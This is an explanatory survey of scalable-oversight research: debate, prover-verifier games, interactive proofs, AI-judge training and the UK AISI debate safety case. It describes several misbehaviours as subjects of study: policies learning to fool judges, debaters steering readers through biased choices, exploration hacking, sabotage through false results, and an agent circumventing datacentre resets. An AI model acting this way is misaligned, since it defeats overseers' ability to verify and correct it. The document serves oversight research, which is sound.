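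The judge, which had seven billion parameters, accepted one solution that failed only at the last step. The problem involved children who had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and the model added these numbers and got 31 instead of 41, a sum the judge could probably have done correctly.

Wang measured speed by counting the training steps until a judge was halfway from its original rate of accepting wrong answers to accepting all of them. A judge with three billion parameters reached this point after about 26 steps against a model a sixth of its size, while a judge with seven billion parameters took about 90 steps against a model a fifth of its size. The judge with the larger size advantage was fooled about 3.5 times sooner, which is the opposite of what the gap explanation predicts.

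Judges that were initially better at scoring right answers above wrong ones were also fooled less deeply, but twelve pairings were too few to separate this effect statistically from the effect of the gap. Judges of similar size from different families varied widely. Only one judge was smaller than the model it supervised, and it solved the problems about as well as that model did. Wang therefore did not test the case that scalable oversight is meant for, in which the judge is much less capable than the model.

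Neither study included an opponent. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* compares debate with consultancy in a setting based on the 2018 image experiment. With a fixed judge, accuracy fell in consultancy as the agent became more capable but stayed level in debate. But debate was barely more accurate than combining the judge's own verdicts on random parts of the image. This suggests the opponent mostly kept the agent from exploiting the judge and did little to help the judge settle harder questions.

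### When a conversation with a model counts as a proof

Zhang and colleagues build the verifier's mistakes into the theory. In their protocol, a person checks details of a model's claim one at a time. The person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails or time runs out, and accepts it once enough checks have passed. The claim must be definitely true or false, and each check that counts as evidence must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model says. A request for clarification does not count as evidence.

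Their example is a conference organiser who checks whether a schedule contains a conflict. Suppose a schedule must meet 100 requirements, a faulty schedule violates only one, and the organiser gets 1% of checks wrong. A random check fails about 2% of the time for the faulty schedule and 1% of the time for a correct one. If a schedule must pass all 150 checks to be accepted, the organiser would accept the faulty schedule 5% of the time and a correct one only 22% of the time.

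If a false claim always violated at least 20 of the requirements, 13 checks would reduce false acceptance to about 5%, and a correct schedule would pass 88% of the time. Probabilistically checkable proofs spread errors out this way, but few ordinary documents do.

The theorem allows the person's mistakes to depend on one another and the questions to depend on the conversation so far. But it requires limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person gets a check wrong, and these limits must hold whatever the model has said before. A 1% error rate measured on ordinary schedules would not be enough if the model could steer the organiser towards the few checks that people reliably get wrong. Systematic error therefore has to be ruled out before the theorem applies. Zhang and colleagues used only models as verifiers, so their simulations provide no estimate of how reliable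 people are.

### Honest debaters with other aims

Even a judge who makes no mistakes controls only the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* distinguishes a debater's task of winning from any other aim it pursues through its choice of arguments. For example, a debater defending a true claim about a medicine might choose facts that also make the reader trust a particular manufacturer, and its opponent would have no false statement to attack.

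In the doubly-efficient protocol, a debater can do this by shifting all its probabilities in the same direction. The information it conveys grows with the square of the shift and in proportion to the number of rounds. Suppose every step should be a fifty-fifty draw, and the debater shifts each probability by a sixth of a percentage point, roughly the most the protocol allows when K is 1. Someone who counted the outcomes could correctly guess whether the shift was upward or downward 54% of the time after 1,000 steps and 85% of the time after 100,000. These results come from a mathematical model of debate, so they show that such a strategy is possible but not that training would produce it.

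## What reached the laboratories' training and safety plans

No AI company appears to have trained a released model by debate, market making or prover-verifier games, so debaters with hidden aims are not yet a practical danger to users. As of December 2026, ideas from interactive proofs have shaped several research training runs, the plans of a team at Google DeepMind and a British government research programme, but there is no public record of their use in training a product.

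### How far each method got

A laboratory can adopt an idea to different degrees. Its researchers may borrow the vocabulary, write a protocol, test it in a small experiment, use it to train a large model for research, and finally use it to train a model released to the public. The table gives an example of each step that each method has reached.

| Step | Debate | Market making | Prover-verifier games |
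|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | UK AISI, 2025 | Leike's AXRP interview, 2023 | OpenAI, 2024 |
| Protocol on paper | Irving and colleagues, 2018 | Hubinger, 2020 | Anil and colleagues, 2021 |
| Small experiment, or one without training | Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Gho and colleagues, 2025 | Anil and colleagues, 2021 |
| Research training run on a large model | Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | None published | Kirchner and colleagues, 2024 |
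| Training of a released model | None published | None published | None published |

The large models in the fourth row were slightly behind the best available at the time. OpenAI's belonged to a family close to the frontier in 2024 but had only light further training. Google DeepMind's was comparable to a mid-sized commercial model that was more than a year old when the results appeared. Hammond and Adam-Day's work with GPT-4o belongs in the same row. All of these runs used tasks with known answers.

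The last row is less certain than the others. Companies publish little about where their training rewards come from, so one of them may have used such a method without saying so.

### Where the researchers went

This work began at OpenAI, which produced the 2018 debate proposal, the human trials and the first large prover-verifier experiment. Kirchner and colleagues credit the prover-verifier experiment to the company's "Superalignment Games team", part of Superalignment, a group that OpenAI set up in 2023 to find ways of supervising models far more capable than people. OpenAI disbanded the group in May 2024, two months before the paper on the experiment came out. By the time it was published, three of its six authors, including Leike, had left the company. OpenAI still called narrowing the performance gap between legible and capable models an important goal, but it does not appear to have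 published a follow-up.

Debate research continued mostly at the organizations its researchers joined. Irving now works at the UK AI Security Institute. Brown-Cohen, who developed doubly-efficient and prover-estimator debate with Irving, worked on Google DeepMind's training runs.

Those runs came from the company's Amplified Oversight team. Kenton and colleagues expect developers to use current models to supply the rewards for training the next generation. Nearly every task has some aspect that no program can check, such as whether code is easy to maintain, and a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, far more than a person could read in time. In this plan, people design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules, rather than judging individual answers. This is a large change from the 2018 proposal, in which human verdicts were the ultimate source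 of the reward.

Kenton and colleagues suspect that a model trained hard enough against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find the judge's flaws unless something in the training prevents this, and they see debate as one way to prevent it. Their main aim is to keep mistakes in supervising ordinary tasks from teaching a model bad habits, rather than to train it on special tests of honesty. They also mention that a model already trained for debate could later hold occasional full debates while in use, so that developers could catch undesirable behaviour. They present all this as research and do not report that Google has trained a released Gemini model this way.

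The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which funds outside research. One of the project's agendas, *Computational Complexity Theory*, lists ten open problems about debate and four about prover-verifier games, but none about market making. It describes every debate protocol so far as insufficient in some way.

Most of the debate problems concern prover-estimator debate. The institute wants a version that restores the counterarguments and cross-examination the protocol dropped. It also asks whether an estimator can be found without an exponential-time algorithm.

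Another problem is that most real arguments have at least one step where a mistake invalidates the whole argument. If nine studies bear on whether a drug is safe, the argument may still hold after an error about one study, but not after a misreading of what "safe" means for the patients in question. The theorems assume that everyone, including the estimator, already knows these fragile steps. UK AISI considers this assumption unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

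The questions about prover-verifier games are more basic. One is simply whether there are good protocols for training a prover.

### The debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Google DeepMind has committed to producing safety cases for future models that cross certain capability thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to similar documents. In May 2025 Marie Buhl and three colleagues at UK AISI sketched what a safety case would look like for a model trained by debate.

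The sketch concerns a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. The main danger is sabotage, for example through false results. Developers send a question to a datacentre with no outside connection. The agent works there for about twelve hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. They ask only conceptual and empirical questions, not ones that depend on values.

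The case rests on four claims.

| Claim | Support in the sketch | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training has come close to an equilibrium of the debate game | A proof that suitable players exist, and signs that further training adds little | Evidence that ordinary training can find the equilibrium and that the model has not held back |
| Near equilibrium, the agent makes few mistakes | A proof that the protocol imitates an ideal, complete debate | Stability, and human judgement without large systematic errors |
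| The error rate stays low when the agent is at work | Continued debate training during use | Evidence that developers have set up this training correctly |
| A few errors cannot cause serious harm | The isolated datacentre and a study of possible attacks | A way to rule out subtle sabotage over many runs |

A model is said to be exploration hacking when it avoids trying a high-reward strategy so that training cannot reinforce it. A debater might, for example, never use a counterargument that it does not want people to know about. The developers would see rewards level off and might think training had finished. One proposed check is to freeze the agent and keep training its opponent. If the agent's reward does not fall much, that is some evidence that the earlier play was sincere. UK AISI has several ideas like this but says nobody yet knows how to get a reliable guarantee.

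The claim about mistakes compares debate with an ideal process, far too large to run, in which the debaters make every possible argument and counterargument and judges rule on every branch. A developer would have to show that real debate gives nearly the same answers as this process and that those answers are true. Obfuscated arguments could make a real debate end differently from the ideal one. Even the ideal process could give false answers if a debater used a word in one sense in one subclaim and in another sense elsewhere, because each judge would see only the end of a branch. Cross-examination would catch this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

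The claim about harm depends on keeping the number of bad actions below what sabotage requires. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, debate training keeps its error rate at or below 0.5%, and successful sabotage requires 20 bad actions. The developers should expect at most five bad actions per run. Over 100 runs, the same error rate allows 500, far more than the agent would need if it could coordinate them across runs. The developers reset the datacentre to prevent this coordination, and the argument fails if the agent can get around the reset.

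This reasoning applies only where a few mistakes cannot do much damage. UK AISI expects this will not be true of the most dangerous superhuman systems. It hopes that developers could still use the method for early systems that help with alignment research, and that parts of the argument could extend to riskier uses.

UK AISI concludes that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". It gives no evidence for two of the supporting claims. The first, which it calls mostly a hunch, is that exploration hacking is the main reason training might settle on the wrong equilibrium. The second is that small errors would not change the outcome of a debate.

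Later work has filled few of these gaps. The theorem about prover-estimator debate came out a month later and supports the claim about mistakes, but only for stable arguments. Google DeepMind's runs give reason for caution about the claim that training has come close to equilibrium. The critic's win rate levelled off while the critic was still quibbling and exaggerating, so a plateau is poor evidence that the players have become honest.

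### What companies have documented

System cards and technical reports, which companies publish alongside new models, are the most likely places to find evidence that a product was trained with debate. But they often describe training too generally to show whether it was. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, for example, says that its reasoning models learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which would be true whether or not the reward came from debate.

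The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using the model's own judgements, combined by voting, as feedback on open-ended questions. On RewardBench, a test of how well models recognise the better of two answers, taking the majority of six votes raised the model's score from 87.0 to 89.6. This is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with repeated verdicts, and repetition does not correct a judge's systematic mistakes.

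OpenAI may have gone further. Shortly before the release of GPT-5 in 2025, The Information reported on a "universal verifier" at the company. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, the verifier automatically rates the quality of a model's answers, even on subjective tasks such as creative writing. OpenAI also reportedly used it for the model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

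The Decoder's account of this system does not support a connection with OpenAI's prover-verifier games of the year before, which the name suggests, or with prover-estimator debate, to which some commentators have compared it. The account mentions no opponent, no prover rewarded for deception and no exchange of questions. A model that grades answers is a judge in the sense of RLAIF, whatever its name. In Sequoia Capital's interview with the Olympiad team, *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, team member Alex Wei spoke of improving the company's reinforcement learning algorithms. He said that the ideas had begun to come together about six months earlier and that the final push took only a couple of months. OpenAI reportedly had a general-purpose grader, but the public evidence does not show how the company trained it or whether interactive proofs influenced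 it.

### Descent or resemblance?

Several training methods look like prover-verifier games or debates. Their developers' citations can help show whether these methods derive from interactive proofs, as can any design feature that would have come only from the theory of interactive proofs.

DeepSeekMath-V2, an openly released model that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language, is the closest match among released models. Shao, Luo and colleagues (*DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025) trained it together with a verifier. Mathematicians first graded a sample of proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors and 0 for a fatally flawed one. The verifier learned to predict these grades and to list the faults in each proof.

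A verifier rewarded only for giving the right grade could invent faults to justify that grade. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a "meta-verifier" to check whether the listed faults were real. The meta-verifier's average quality score for the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's grades stayed as accurate.

The proof-writing model also had to grade its own work. Provided that it followed the required format, its reward was

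R = 0.76 × (verifier's grade) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own grade) × (quality of its self-assessment).

The accuracy of the model's grade for its own proof is 1 minus the difference from the verifier's grade. If the verifier finds a fatal flaw, a model that reports the flaw and explains it well receives 0.24, while a model that claims the proof is perfect receives 0. A complete proof with an accurate self-assessment receives 1. These rewards encourage honesty as long as the verifier is right. If the verifier misses the flaw, a model that falsely claims a perfect proof can receive the full reward.

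As the model improved, its proofs became harder to check, and Shao and colleagues used them to train the verifier further. In the last two rounds they did this without human graders. The verifier examined each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked the faults it reported. A proof received a grade of 1 if no check found a real fault. Shao and colleagues report that these grades agreed well with experts' grades. Still, if the verifier consistently missed some kind of flaw, this procedure would have labelled proofs with that flaw correct and trained the next verifier to accept similar ones.

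The method closely resembles OpenAI's game, since in both a verifier and a prover take turns improving. But Shao and colleagues cite no work on debate, prover-verifier games or interactive proofs. Their method also has no prover that tries to deceive the verifier and no verifier weaker than the prover, both of which would be essential in those theories. The prover started as a copy of the verifier. They say they developed the method because rewarding correct final answers does not guarantee correct reasoning and cannot be used for theorems that have no numerical answer.

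*RLAC* comes closer to the logic of debate. A critic objects to a generator's output, and an external check determines whether the objections are valid. An output is correct exactly when it meets every requirement, so checking one requirement is enough if the critic always picks a failed requirement whenever there is one. The 2018 debate proposal used the same structure in its two-round game, where a solution counts as correct if the judge accepts it whatever the critique.

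This structure requires far fewer checks. For eight-sentence biographies, an eight-billion-parameter model reached a factual accuracy of 0.889 after 76,800 checks, while a method that checked every fact reached 0.867 after 438,949. Training the critic also mattered in code generation. When the researchers kept the critic fixed, the share of its tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, because the generator learned to avoid them. The share stayed above 39% when they trained the critic.

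Yet the researchers did not present the method as a form of debate. For the critic's search for the worst case, they cite work on adversarial robustness, which trains image classifiers on inputs designed to fool them. Their discussion of related methods covers reward models, checklists and model judges. They seem to have reached the same idea by another route.

OpenAI trained CriticGPT in 2024 to write critiques of computer code for human reviewers. It has closer personal ties to this line of research, because its lead author, Nat McAleese, also worked on the company's prover-verifier experiment. Kirchner and colleagues group critiques with debate because both depend on the hypothesis that recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. But that hypothesis, which editors also rely on, is much older and more general than interactive proofs.

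OpenAI's prover-verifier game clearly draws on interactive proofs. Kirchner and colleagues took their definitions of completeness and soundness partly from work in that field, and they compare their set-up to learning a way of verifying problems in NP. But they note that their method can also be seen as adversarial training of the verifier. A researcher who knew only the literature on robust classifiers might have arrived at much the same procedure by training a classifier, attacking it, adding the successful attacks to its training data and repeating.

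Debate also has more than one source. The 2018 proposal took its complexity argument from the theory of interactive proofs and its training method from Go programs that play against themselves. Generative adversarial networks, introduced in 2014, had already made it familiar to train two networks against each other. One network produces images and the other tries to tell them from real ones, so each improves by exposing the other's weaknesses. Google DeepMind's format, in which a judge reads a solution and a critique of it, could have come from any of these sources or from courtroom practice.

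Some features, such as random questions, separated provers and cryptographic commitments, are much harder to trace to anything but proof theory. Among training runs on large models, Hammond and Adam-Day's is the clearest case, because it included a game with two separated provers. OpenAI's game had a single message and no questions. Google DeepMind's debates, DeepSeekMath-V2 and *RLAC* had none of these features.

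Resemblance to proof theory is poor evidence that a training method came from it. Amit and colleagues can reasonably describe reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as an implementation of their own approach, but the companies using it could have arrived at it independently, because rewarding a program for a correct result is an obvious idea.

Interactive proofs have influenced large training runs mostly by changing how researchers state the oversight problem. Researchers have learned to ask separately whether honest answers pass and whether deceptive ones fail, and some now train a deceiver to find out. At that scale, they have hardly tried the mechanisms that the classical theorems depend on.

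### Proofs that need no conversation

In mathematics, AI developers increasingly have access to a verifier that makes no mistakes of judgement. Proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle are programs that check every step of a proof written in a formal language. According to Shao and colleagues, once such a proof compiles, it is guaranteed to be correct.

In mid-2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science whose main results had not advanced for at least a decade. An internal version of its Astra model found each solution for less than $2,000 in computing costs, according to Willison (2026), and the published files include formalisations in Lean 4. OpenAI did not say how many other problems the model had attempted without success.

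A formal proof works like a certificate for a problem in NP. The prover sends one message and the verifier checks all of it. The verifier is a computer, so it can check a proof of a million lines without losing accuracy or being influenced by style. It doesn't need an opponent to point out the weak step or random questions to deter the prover from cheating. The guarantee is the same whether the proof comes from a person, a reliable model or a model that is trying to deceive.

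Progress in formal mathematics shows how useful a sound verifier is where one exists, but it is little evidence for or against debate. Interaction adds power only for claims that have no written proof short enough to check, and a theorem that a model has proved in Lean already has a proof that can be checked.

People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they intended. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone writing it in Lean put "positive whole numbers" in place of "primes", Lean would accept a one-line proof, since any such number n is 1 + (n − 1). The proof would be valid, but it wouldn't settle the conjecture. Checking a short statement is still far easier than checking a long proof, and interactive proofs were meant to reduce the work of oversight in a similar way.

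The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad allows a rough comparison between formal and informal proofs. Seed-Prover, which writes formal proofs, and DeepSeekMath-V2, which writes proofs in ordinary language, each solved five of the six problems. DeepSeekMath-V2's final proofs had passed all 64 of the model's own checks, but Shao and colleagues still asked mathematicians to confirm them.

Outside mathematics and some software, there is usually no formal statement to check, so a developer who wants to reward a model for writing good contracts still has to rely on a fallible judge.
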